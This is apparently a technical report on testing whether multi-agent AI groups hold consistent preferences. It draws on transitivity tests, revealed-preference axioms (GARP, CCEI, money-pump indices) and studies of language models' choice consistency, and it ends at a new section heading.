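In the *mixture model*, the chooser may hold several transitive rankings and draw one at random each time it answers. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of the venues on offer is nearest to where she has just taught. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her totals form a cycle, but on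 any given day her ranking by distance is transitive.

The mixture model still restricts the probabilities. No ranking can place a above b, b above c *and* c above a, so at most two of these three statements are true on any draw. Averaged over draws, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2:

P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2

Replacing P(c,a) with 1 − P(a,c) gives the usual form, called the *triangle inequality*:

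P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

With up to five options, choices fit the mixture model exactly when every such inequality holds. With six or more, the inequalities are not enough, and a tester has to check directly whether some weighting of all possible rankings reproduces the choice probabilities.

Suppose the three agents from Condorcet's example, who rank the options abc, bca and cab, form a group in which one agent, drawn at random for each question, answers for all three. Two of the three agents hold each preference in the cycle, so the group chooses a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 2/3 each. Since P(a,c) is 1/3, the group fails weak stochastic transitivity. But it satisfies the triangle inequality exactly at its limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The table compares this group with three other invented choosers.

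| Chooser | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with occasional slips | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clear on neighbours, less sure of the extremes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Condorcet's agents with a random spokesperson | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Condorcet's agents voting by majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

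The second row uses another example from Regenwetter and colleagues. If someone who chooses the nearest venue prefers a to b on 90 percent of days and b to c on 90 percent, they must prefer a to c on at least 80 percent, so no mixture of rankings can produce 70 percent. Weak stochastic transitivity permits 70 percent because it depends only on which side of one half each probability falls.

Whether the group with the random spokesperson counts as transitive therefore depends only on which model the tester uses. Regenwetter and colleagues favour the mixture model for people because a person whose circumstances or mood change can still be consistent at every moment. This defence is weaker for a group of AI agents. If the tester clears the memory and holds the conditions fixed, nothing relevant changes between trials except chance and who speaks for the group. A group that lets a random member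 answer passes the mixture test by construction, however deeply its members disagree. A pass shows that the choices could come from transitive rankings, so a tester who wants to know whether the group acts on a single ranking should also check weak stochastic transitivity.

The pair probabilities also don't show how often a single run contains a cycle, which matters to users. If the group draws a spokesperson once and keeps it for all three questions, no run contains a cycle. If it draws a new spokesperson for each question, the chance of a cycle in a run is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third, which is more than coin flips would produce. Both procedures give the same pair probabilities, so both pass the mixture test.

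### How many trials a test needs

An estimate of a probability p from n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 2/3 and 20 trials, the standard error is 0.105. Since 2/3 is 0.167 above one half, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 100 trials, the standard error falls to 0.047 and the difference rises to about 3.5 standard errors.

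The difference is larger still for a whole cycle, because the tester has to detect all three preferences. Suppose the tester counts a preference as detected only when the group picks an option in at least 15 of 20 trials, which a fair coin would do about 2 percent of the time. The group with the random spokesperson would meet that threshold about 30 percent of the time on a given pair, and about 3 percent of the time on all three. With 100 trials and a threshold of 59, which a fair coin would reach about 4 percent of the time, the tester would detect all three preferences nearly 90 percent of the time.

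The same group lies exactly on the boundary of what the mixture model allows, so sampling error alone will make its observed frequencies violate the triangle inequality in nearly half of all experiments. Rejecting the model whenever the raw frequencies fall outside its limits would therefore often be wrong.

These figures help in planning, but the final analysis should test all the conditions together. Five options contain ten triples, each of which can cycle in two directions. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize studies that looked only for the cycle they expected, and studies that ran a separate test on each pair. Separate tests raise the risk of a false alarm, and correcting for the number of tests makes real violations hard to detect. Standard tests also assume that the best-fitting probabilities lie inside the region a model allows. When data violate the model, those probabilities lie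 on the region's edge, and the usual significance tables are wrong.

Errors of this kind made human preferences look more cyclic than the data justified. Tversky reported cycles among eight people he had chosen from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Later researchers corrected the statistics and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the mixture model and also found only one clear departure. In their own experiment, both significant violations came from the same student. To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 choosers that did not fit the model, with 20 trials per pair, and the test rejected 76.6 percent of them.

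They also object to forcing a choice. When a truly indifferent chooser has to pick, its probabilities settle near one half, and small samples of such choices easily produce false majority cycles. They recommend letting people state indifference. The charity's specification keeps scoring simple by requiring every agent to vote for one option, so its tester should be cautious about any cycle made up of pairs where the choices split almost evenly.

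### Cycle tests on single language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran an early test of AI using these models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of five gambles, three of them Tversky's. Half were *base* models, which only continue text, and half were *chat* or *instruct* models, which Meta had trained further to answer users. They wrote each question in six formats, with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. They showed every pair in both orders under ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 trials, and allowed only a one-token answer.

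For each combination of model, gamble set and format, they merged the two orders, which left 20 choices per pair. They computed *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better the data support one statistical model than another. They compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, each separately, with an unrestricted model that allows any probabilities. A value above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

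Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors counted against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with a dollar sign. The researchers suggest that the extra training these models received may have made their answers more variable.

The low failure rate is weaker evidence of real preferences than it looks, because a language model that always names whichever gamble comes first would also pass. When the two orders are merged, such a model chooses each gamble in exactly half of the trials, and probabilities of one half easily satisfy every triangle inequality. The mixture model allows only about 5 percent of all possible sets of probabilities for five options, so data well inside it yield a high Bayes factor in its favour, even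 if the language model ignores the gambles altogether. Results from the base models in the experiment consistently favoured the mixture model. The base models may have had real preferences, but the merged counts cannot rule out that they chose by position. A tester should look at the two orders separately first, and should require at least some probabilities far from one half before treating a pass as evidence of a ranking.

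A later study by some of the same researchers did keep the orders apart, and its results were much worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The researchers grouped the acts into six levels of severity and presented all 21 pairs of principles at each level in both orders. This gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models.

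The researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2" before it produced any text, instead of repeating the questions. This gives an exact probability from one call. The method doesn't transfer to a group that deliberates, because the group's answer depends on a whole conversation and can't be read from any single model's probabilities. The researchers also had to switch off reasoning, which may matter because Tak and colleagues found better compliance in models that reason before answering.

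Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weak condition, meaning that the AI model followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 fitted a single ranking that the AI model followed at least 90 percent of the time, and 6 of those came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The mixture model, which the researchers checked against all 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles, fitted 13 sets.

This reverses the pattern in the gambles experiment, where the mixture model usually did best. One likely reason is that language models often give near-certain answers. If a model always chooses x over y and y over z but is undecided between x and z, its probabilities of 1, 1 and 1/2 pass the weak condition but break the triangle inequality, because 1 + 1 − 1/2 is greater than 1. The scoring also differed, since a failure required substantial evidence against transitivity in the gambles experiment, while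 any shortfall counted in the moral one.

Swapping which act came first changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group of acts, xAI's Grok model ranked harm to physical care as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. A group of agents may inherit this sensitivity to order from its members, and discussion could either cancel or strengthen it.

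### What pooled data can hide

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over the six severity groups and both orders, as many evaluations of AI morality do. Four of the five models now satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture model, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Google's Gemini had not fitted the mixture model in any of its 12 separate sets, but its averaged data did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged data matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

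Averaging has this effect because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. If every separate set fits the mixture model, their average must fit it too, but sets that don't fit may also have an average that does. With the weak condition, pooling can also make sets that pass separately fail together. Suppose that the charity's group has probabilities P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(a,c) of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 when one agent opens the discussion, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 when another does. The numbers are the researchers', but the setting is invented. The first set fits the ranking abc and the second fits bca. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle that neither set contains.

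Pooling over different choosers raises the same difficulty. A share of 60 percent for the clinic may mean that every group of agents picks the clinic 60 percent of the time, or that 60 percent of groups always pick it and the rest never do. *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses data from a snack experiment to show how this can mislead. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84 percent.

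One explanation is that a chocolate bar is hard to compare with fruit, so that people choose less reliably between them. But four types of people with fixed tastes and no difficulty at all would also produce these figures:

- 58 percent rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit.
- 23 percent rank fruit first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16 percent rank fruit first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3 percent rank KitKat first, then fruit, then M&M's.

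Adding up the types that prefer KitKat to fruit gives 61 percent, and the other two figures also come out right.

The paper calls pooled choices *collectively rationalizable* by a model if they are a weighted average of individual choice patterns that each satisfy it. This can be tested without knowing who the individuals are. Pooled probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for example, fail the test when the model says that choices depend only on utility differences, because no mixture of such people can produce them. Some comparisons must then really be harder than others. In the snack data and in a second experiment, on judgments of how similar images look, differences between people alone explained the results well. This explanation accounted for more of the real data than difficulty of comparison did. It also ruled out more randomly generated data, so its better fit did not come from a looser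 model.

If a collective's pooled record combines two speaking orders, two wordings or two versions of the instructions, a good fit to the mixture model may reflect those changes in conditions. The charity's tester should therefore analyse each condition separately before pooling, and should publish the table for each condition along with the pooled one.

### Is a single model a unified baseline?

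One agent working alone seems the natural baseline for testing whether working as a group introduces inconsistency. The comparison is simple if that agent has a single ranking of the options, but Chawla and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it does. Their "parliament of thoughts" treats a model as a collection of perspectives.

Their test starts from strong stochastic transitivity. They order every three of the 50 items in a task by overall share of wins. The condition requires the first item to beat the third at least as often as the first beats the second or the second beats the third. They measure how far each trio falls short of this and average the shortfalls. Random error alone produces some shortfall, so they also fit a curve under which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two items' overall scores, and simulate 1,000 data sets from it with the same number of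 trials. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a model with up to five latent rankings, in which each answer either follows one of the rankings or, with some probability, is a coin flip. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most combinations of language model and task, several rankings predicted the hidden answers at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives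 of isotopes.

The number of rankings varied widely. The researchers report an effective count, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. On the moral dilemmas, it was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 2.57 for answers pooled from many people. By this measure, the DeepSeek model's answers were more divided than the pooled human answers. Gemma 4 31B also needed only one ranking for city populations and half-lives, but 3.12 for jokes.

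DeepSeek's count of rankings is close to five, the most the method allows, and in the researchers' trials on artificial data the method recovered five rankings less reliably than four or fewer. On factual questions, the rankings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Extra rankings also don't explain all the inconsistency, some of which may come from difficulty in comparing particular items. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking for half-lives, but within fixed wordings and orders its typical excess shortfall there was 0.031, against 0.021 for DeepSeek-R1, which had about four. The researchers also note that errors correlated across items could look like multiple rankings.

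A tester can't assume that a single model follows one ranking. How consistently it does so depends on the model and the questions, so the tester has to measure this before running the group, using the same options and number of trials. When a model does follow one ranking, as Gemma 4 31B seems to on three of the four tasks, cycles in a group of its copies are easier to trace to the group's procedure.

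If a model holds several rankings, a group of its copies can be less consistent than a single copy. Suppose that each of five copies answers every question from one of Condorcet's three rankings, drawn at random. Each copy chooses a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 2/3 each. These probabilities add up to 2, the limit for any mixture of rankings, so each copy passes the mixture test. If the five copies vote, the majority makes each of these choices with probability 192/243, or about 0.79. The three probabilities then add up to about 2.37, so the group fails the test.

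## Testing budget choices and resistance to exploitation

Tests for preference cycles can show that a group's choices don't fit one ranking, but not how much the inconsistency would cost it. Economists measure that cost by giving a chooser a fixed sum to spend at several sets of prices. Each purchase is a choice of one combination of goods over all the others the chooser could have afforded, so a few purchases provide a lot of information about its preferences. Economists can then use the prices to express any contradiction between purchases as an amount of money.

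Suppose two of the charity's agents take turns spending €10 on crates of mosquito nets and crates of schoolbooks. Agent 1 gives most weight to books, and Agent 2 to nets. The two prices swap overnight.

| | Price of nets | Price of books | The group buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Agent 1 decides) | €1 | €2 | 2 nets, 4 books | €10 | €8 |
| Day 2 (Agent 2 decides) | €2 | €1 | 4 nets, 2 books | €10 | €8 |

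On day 1 the group could have bought the bundle with more nets and kept €2, but it bought the one with more books. On day 2 it did the opposite.

### From purchases to a score

A bundle that the chooser buys is *directly revealed preferred* to any other bundle that the chooser could have afforded at the time. The preference is strict if the other bundle cost less, because the chooser could then have bought it plus a little more of everything. This assumes that the chooser wants more of the goods and so isn't indifferent between all bundles.

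The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends these comparisons along chains. If the chooser's purchases show A preferred to B and B preferred to C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C. The choices violate GARP if, for any such pair, C is also directly and strictly revealed preferred to A. A tester can list the direct preferences, link them into chains and check whether a strict preference closes any chain into a loop. The loop in the example has two steps.

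The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this check captures everything that maximizing a utility function implies for such data. As Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, state the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good fits all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra crates never become more valuable as the pile grows.) The theorem also turns the test into a search for numbers. For each day *t*, the tester looks for a utility level U(t) and a positive number λ(t), the value of an extra euro that day, such that for every two days *s* and *t*

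U(t) − U(s) ≥ λ(t) × (cost of *t*'s bundle − cost of *s*'s bundle), with both costs at day *t*'s prices.

In the example, this requires U(1) − U(2) ≥ 2λ(1) and U(2) − U(1) ≥ 2λ(2). Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 2λ(1) + 2λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function fits.

Each agent alone would have passed. Suppose that Agent 1 always spends a fifth of its money on nets and the rest on books. On day 2 it would have bought 1 crate of nets and 8 of books, which would have cost €17 at day 1's prices, so its day 1 purchase did not reject that bundle. Agent 2, with the shares reversed, is consistent in the same way. The pair would also have passed if each agent had controlled €5 every day. Together they would have bought 5 crates of nets and 2.5 of books on day 1 and the reverse on day 2, and neither bundle was affordable on the other day. The agents disagree just as much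 under that arrangement, so the failure comes from passing control back and forth. (Fixed shares of the money don't always guarantee a pass. They do here because each agent spends the same fraction on nets at any price.)

GARP gives only a yes or a no, and one trivial slip in 25 purchases counts as a failure. Economists have therefore devised several indices of how bad a failure is. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, a study of shoppers in southern China, describe four, which give these scores for the two days:

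| Index | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) | The largest fraction to which the tester can shrink every budget and still find a utility function that fits | 0.8 |
| Money pump index | The share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the loop | 0.2 |
| Houtman-Maks index | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 0.5 |
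| Minimum cost index | The cheapest way to break every loop by ignoring some of the preferences, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

The CCEI is 0.8 because a budget of €8 is just enough to buy the other day's bundle. At that budget, neither bundle is strictly preferred to the other, so a group indifferent between them could have made both purchases. A CCEI of 0.8 means the group may have wasted up to 20 percent of what it spent.

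The money pump index is based on a hypothetical trader who buys the bundle with more nets at day 1's prices and the bundle with more books at day 2's prices, for €8 each. The trader sells each bundle to the group for €10 on the day the group wants it. The trader spends €16 and receives €20, so the group loses €4 of the €20 it paid.

The CCEI and the money pump index add up to 1 here only because the two contradictions are equally large. If the rejected bundle had cost €9.50 on day 2, the CCEI would be 0.95, since shrinking the budgets by 5 percent breaks the loop at day 2, its weakest point. The money pump index would be 0.125, because it averages the waste over both days. A tester who cares about exploitation should report both the CCEI and the money pump index.

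### One utility function or several

Economists who study families have long dealt with groups that spend one budget. The *unitary* model treats a household as a single decision-maker with one utility function, so the household's purchases must satisfy GARP. The *collective* model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member a utility function and assumes only that the household reaches an efficient bargain, one that no affordable alternative could improve for one member without hurting the other. For two members, this amounts to maximizing

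U₁ + μ(t) × U₂,

where μ(t) is the second member's bargaining weight in situation *t*. If μ never changes, the weighted sum is itself a utility function for the household, and the household's total purchases satisfy GARP. If μ moves with prices, income or anything else, they may not. The two agents who take turns are an extreme case, in which all the bargaining power moves from one to the other overnight.

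*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) compared the two models on Russian survey data covering 21 kinds of goods, with eight observations per household between 1994 and 2003. All 108 single people satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples did not. The researchers could divide each of these couples' observations into consecutive periods that each satisfied GARP, as one would expect if bargaining power had shifted between periods.

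They then tested a necessary condition of the collective model. Whenever a couple bought one bundle and could have afforded another, at least one partner must have preferred the bundle they bought. The test checks whether any assignment of these preferences to the partners keeps each partner's preferences consistent and means the couple never passed up an affordable bundle that both preferred. All 148 couples passed. But the 117 couples that satisfied GARP were bound to pass, and the researchers acknowledge that the condition may be too loose for real data to violate. A violation requires at least three goods and three observations, so the agents in the nets-and-books example could not violate the condition whatever they chose.

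In a more controlled experiment, by contrast, pairs of people who knew each other were almost as consistent as individuals when choosing snacks and drinks for small stakes. Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011), in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, recruited 102 students who came as 51 pairs of friends or romantic partners. At each of nine sets of prices, they divided €10 between wine, orange juice and M&Ms, once alone and once as a pair. Half the pairs made the joint decisions first. GARP held exactly for 92 percent of the individuals and 90 percent of the pairs.

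The pairs also reported who would get how much of each product, which allowed a sharper test of the collective model. Only 63 percent of pairs fitted the model exactly when bargaining weights were held constant, compared with 84 percent when the weights were unrestricted. The researchers scored each model by its pass rate minus the rate at which randomly assembled choices would pass, and allowed for small errors in the choices. The best collective models scored about 88 points and the best unitary model 72. The top-scoring model let the weights vary by up to 10 percent around a constant and tolerated errors of 2.5 percent. So a pair can behave much like one consumer and still be better described as two people whose influence on the outcome varies a little.

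A tester can give each AI agent the group's budgets alone, record what it would buy, and use these choices, which household economists usually lack, to estimate how much weight each agent had in each group purchase. This works only if an agent has the same preferences in the group as alone, and evidence from people gives some reason for doubt. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, used household surveys from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain to test whether single people and people in couples have the same distribution of preferences, allowing for people's choice of partner. The test rejected this hypothesis in all three countries. With AI agents, a tester can check more directly whether preferences change by recording each agent's private allocation before and after the discussion.

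Larger groups remain almost untested. *Collective Rationality* (Cai, 2025) is a registered experiment in which groups of three and groups of five students divide points between two risky accounts, with 40 groups of each size. Each student first makes 25 choices alone. The groups then make 25 joint choices. For each joint choice, every member names an allocation, and the group then goes through a stage such as structured discussion or silent voting. The main outcomes are the CCEIs of the individuals and of the groups. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The design would transfer easily to language models, since the tester would only have to replace the students with agents.

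### Short loops and long ones

The length of the loops in a failing record can be a clue to how the group decides. In an example that Aguiar and colleagues take from earlier work, a chooser buys three goods at three sets of prices.

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 5 | 4, 1, 1 | **22** | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 25 | **22** | 13 |
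| 3 | 1, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 13 | 25 | **22** |

The chooser took bundle 1 when bundle 2 was cheaper, bundle 2 when bundle 3 was cheaper, and bundle 3 when bundle 1 was cheaper. These choices form a three-step loop, which violates GARP. But no two purchases contradict each other, because whenever the chooser took one bundle over another, it could not afford the first on the day it bought the second. With no two-step loops, the record satisfies the *weak* generalized axiom. The trader's trick would still extract 27 of the 66 euros spent. A tester who averages only over two-step loops, as the shopper study does, would miss this loop.

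The paper's main theorem is that choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when several "selves", each with its own utility function and grouped into coalitions, could have produced them. The chooser prefers one bundle to another if every self in at least one coalition does. Any two coalitions must share a member, which prevents two-step reversals. If one coalition strictly preferred A to B and another strictly preferred B to A, the shared member would have to prefer each bundle to the other, which is impossible. Longer loops remain possible because a different coalition can settle each comparison.

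Under majority voting, coalitions overlap because any two majorities of five agents share at least one agent. If any single agent can decide for the group, the coalitions don't overlap. Aguiar and colleagues prove that such a group will produce two-step loops at some prices, unless its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a standard utility maximizer. We would therefore expect two-step loops in a group's purchases if control passes from agent to agent, as with the nets and books. A record with only longer loops fits majority rule better.

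The inference holds for majority rule only if the group buys a bundle that no majority would swap for another affordable one, and with many possible bundles, such a bundle may not exist. If the agents vote through a list of bundles, the winner can depend on the list's order, and two-step reversals can return. The theorem shows only that the choices look as if the selves existed. The test needs at least three goods, because with two goods the weak axiom and GARP are equivalent.

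### What budget tests have found in language models

In a 2023 test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices became much less consistent when the format changed. In the basic version, the model's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 in each of the four domains, against 0.963 to 0.985 for people, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs per domain had no violations. When the researchers stated the same prices the other way round, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, and the model barely cut its purchases of what had become more expensive. When they replaced free division of the 100 points with a list of 11 options, the averages ranged from 0.780 to 0.908. The researchers suspect that the model fell back on familiar patterns, such as splitting the points evenly when prices were unfamiliar and choosing the first or last item in a list.

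A fallback like this won't always lower the score. A chooser that spends half its money on each good at any price satisfies GARP perfectly, since it acts as if it maximized the product of the two quantities. Five agents that all default to an even split would also satisfy it, without weighing the options. Testers should check that the group's division of spending changes with prices before they take a high CCEI as evidence of considered preferences.

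The format matters more for a group because its agents must combine their quantities into one choice. Five agents will rarely divide 100 points the same way, so a majority vote needs a short list of options, the format that hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance. Averaging the agents' divisions avoids the list, but a group that averages is a different collective from one that votes, so the tester should report which method the group used.

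Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the method to moral opinions. He asked 39 models five questions, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and whether to accept some risk to a few people if it saves many. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose among 100 combinations of answers, all satisfying a constraint that linked the answers the way a budget links the quantities a shopper can buy. He supplied the combinations because language models often make arithmetic mistakes when they have to satisfy a constraint themselves. More agreement is not always better, so the theory assumes that each model has an ideal set of answers and prefers combinations closer to it. For the same reason, the constraint could also make answers rise together.

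Seror compared each model's choices with simulated random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored better than 95 percent of their simulated counterparts, and two of those seven scored better than 99 percent. He describes the seven as having approximately stable moral preferences, and notes that every provider had at least one such model. However, if all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would be expected to pass the 95 percent threshold, and 32 did not pass it. No model satisfied GARP strictly. The design may have caused some violations, because a random list of 100 combinations may not include the one a consistent model would have picked. The results are evidence of some structure in the choices of a minority of models from 2024 or earlier, but they are a weak basis for expecting a group of such models to have one moral outlook.

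At least among people, a consistency score from one kind of decision is also a weak guide to the score from another. In their 2025 shopper study, Chen and colleagues computed scores for 1,055 supermarket customers, once from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and once from 22 experimental choices between risky accounts. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, involving risk, sharing money and food, and their scores correlated moderately across the tasks. For supermarket purchases, correlations between categories of goods and between years were mostly low. The researchers found that supermarket choices were more random and varied with season, discounts and time of day, while experimental choices reflected learning and rules of thumb.

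Noise in the supermarket scores may partly explain the lack of correlation. Even so, a charity that wants to know whether its agents will allocate grants consistently should test them on grants, in the format they will see in use, rather than rely on a high score on two gambles.

### Offering the group a sequence of trades

An index is a calculation of how much a trader could have taken from the group. A tester can also act as the trader and measure how much the group actually gives up. The tester gives the group a purse and a grant for one project, offers to switch the grant to another project for a small fee, carries out every switch the group accepts, and counts the money left at the end. The stakes should be real, with the grant paid to whichever project the group finally leaves it with.

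The charity's group with the majority cycle would accept three €1 offers that take it from the school to the well, to the clinic and back to the school, and the tester can repeat these offers until the purse runs out. Paying to move to a grant it prefers is not in itself a loss for the group, because a consistent group would do so too, though with three options it would pay at most twice. The tester should therefore count as a loss only the fees the group has paid by the time it returns to a grant it held before.

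If a random spokesperson answers for Condorcet's three agents, the group accepts each of these offers with probability 2/3, so a tester who repeats refused offers needs 4.5 offers per lap on average. A group that accepts offers by coin flip also loses money, though it takes six offers per lap on average, so the loss alone doesn't show that a group has cyclic preferences. Offering the same trades in reverse helps to separate the cases. The majority-vote group refuses every reversed offer, the random-spokesperson group accepts a third of them, and the coin-flip group accepts half.

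A group may avoid being exploited if it knows the whole sequence of trades in advance. Suppose the tester announces the three offers and says that a refusal will end the trading. The group can work out that if it accepts the second offer and gets the clinic, it will then pay to go back to the school, leaving it €3 poorer. If it refuses the second offer, it keeps the well, which it prefers to the school. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with the well for €1. Its preferences are still cyclic, but this pump no longer works. The tester should therefore run the trades with and without an announcement, and with the agents' memory on and off, since agents that can't remember earlier trades can't notice that they are returning to where they started.

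Showing a chooser its own cycle might also lead it to change its preferences. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They drew sets of six cards from the strategy game Dominion, asked each model which card of every pair it would rather have, and searched the answers for cycles. They then showed the model a cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-Turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, always chose to remove them. It did so across six phrasings of the question, including ones that asked whether it wanted to *keep* the cycle.

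The researchers only asked the models about their preferences. They did not check whether the cycles disappeared afterwards, and no model traded anything. Their result also may not carry over to a group. When a majority vote creates the cycle, each agent's own ranking is already consistent, so no agent has a cycle to remove. The agents would have to change the voting rule or agree to follow one fixed order, and a tester could include these options.

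Forecasts allow a similar test, because a probability is also a price for a bet. Suppose two agents forecast whether a clinic will open on time (event A) and whether it will then treat 1,000 patients in its first year (event B). The group reports the average of their answers.

| | Chance of A | Chance of B if A happens | Chance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
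| Group average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Each agent's third answer is the product of its first two, but the group's third answer is 41 percent, while its first two multiply to 25 percent. A trader can exploit this by selling the group a ticket for €41 that pays €100 if both events happen. The trader then pays the group €25 for a ticket that pays €50 if the clinic opens on time. If it does, the trader uses the €50 to buy a ticket from the group that pays €100 if the clinic then reaches 1,000 patients. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps €16. A tester can run this on any group that answers linked forecasting questions one by one. The contradiction disappears if the group averages only the agents' probabilities for complete outcomes and derives its other answers from those averages.

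### Committees that need unanimous consent

Money-pump arguments purport to show that a chooser who breaks a rule of consistency can be led into a certain loss. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops them for several rules, including completeness. A committee that acts only when every member agrees seems to be a counterexample to the argument for completeness. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that such a committee can lack a complete ranking of its options without falling for the usual pumps.

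The two agents from earlier agree only that the clinic is better than the well. One ranks clinic, well, school, and the other ranks school, clinic, well. If the group holds the well, both accept an exchange for the clinic. If it holds the clinic, the second agent wants to exchange it for the school, but the first vetoes this. If it holds the school, the first wants to exchange it for the clinic, but the second vetoes this. The group therefore has no preference between the clinic and the school, which is different from being indifferent. An extra €1 on either option would tip an indifferent group towards it, but here each agent would still veto an exchange for the option it ranks lower.

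No sequence of trades can exploit this group as a money pump, because every exchange it accepts leaves both agents better off by their own rankings, even after the fee. A series of such exchanges can't return the group to its starting grant with less money, since that would leave both agents worse off than at the start. This holds for any number of agents, as long as each has a consistent ranking.

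The protection depends on what happens when the agents disagree. Suppose the group instead makes any exchange that at least one agent wants. It holds the school grant plus a €1 bonus, and the tester offers the clinic. The first agent wants it, so the group swaps. Then the tester offers the school without the bonus. The second agent wants that, so the group swaps again. It has lost a sure €1, even though it doesn't rank the two options in either exchange. Gustafsson uses a sequence of this form to argue against incomplete preferences. A group could avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but it can't follow this rule if the tester clears the agents' memory between trades.

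The protection also fails when agents are absent. If the first agent is offline when the tester offers the school in place of the clinic, the second accepts and pays €1. If the second is then offline when the tester offers the clinic back, the first accepts and pays another €1. The group has its clinic again but has lost €2. This is another form of the nets-and-books failure, and it can happen in a system that drops agents partway through a run.

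Even when vetoes work perfectly, they can also block exchanges that together would benefit every agent. Suppose the group holds a school grant in one town and a clinic grant in another, and can exchange each for the other kind. In the first town, the first agent would gain 10 points from the exchange and the second would lose 2. In the second town, the gains and losses are reversed. If the agents decide on each exchange separately, the one who would lose vetoes it, and nobody gains anything. If they agreed beforehand to accept both, each would be 8 points better off.

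In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members of such a committee have reason to strike bargains that fill the gaps in its preferences. A bargain that settles every choice in advance, with a fixed weight for each agent, gives the group a single utility function, as in the household model with constant bargaining power. So a committee with vetoes can be safe from exploitation by a trader and still miss gains that its members could get by bargaining. To detect this, a tester has to offer exchanges in packages as well as singly, and record which grant the group held at each offer.

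## Testing whether wording, menu or point of contact changes the choice

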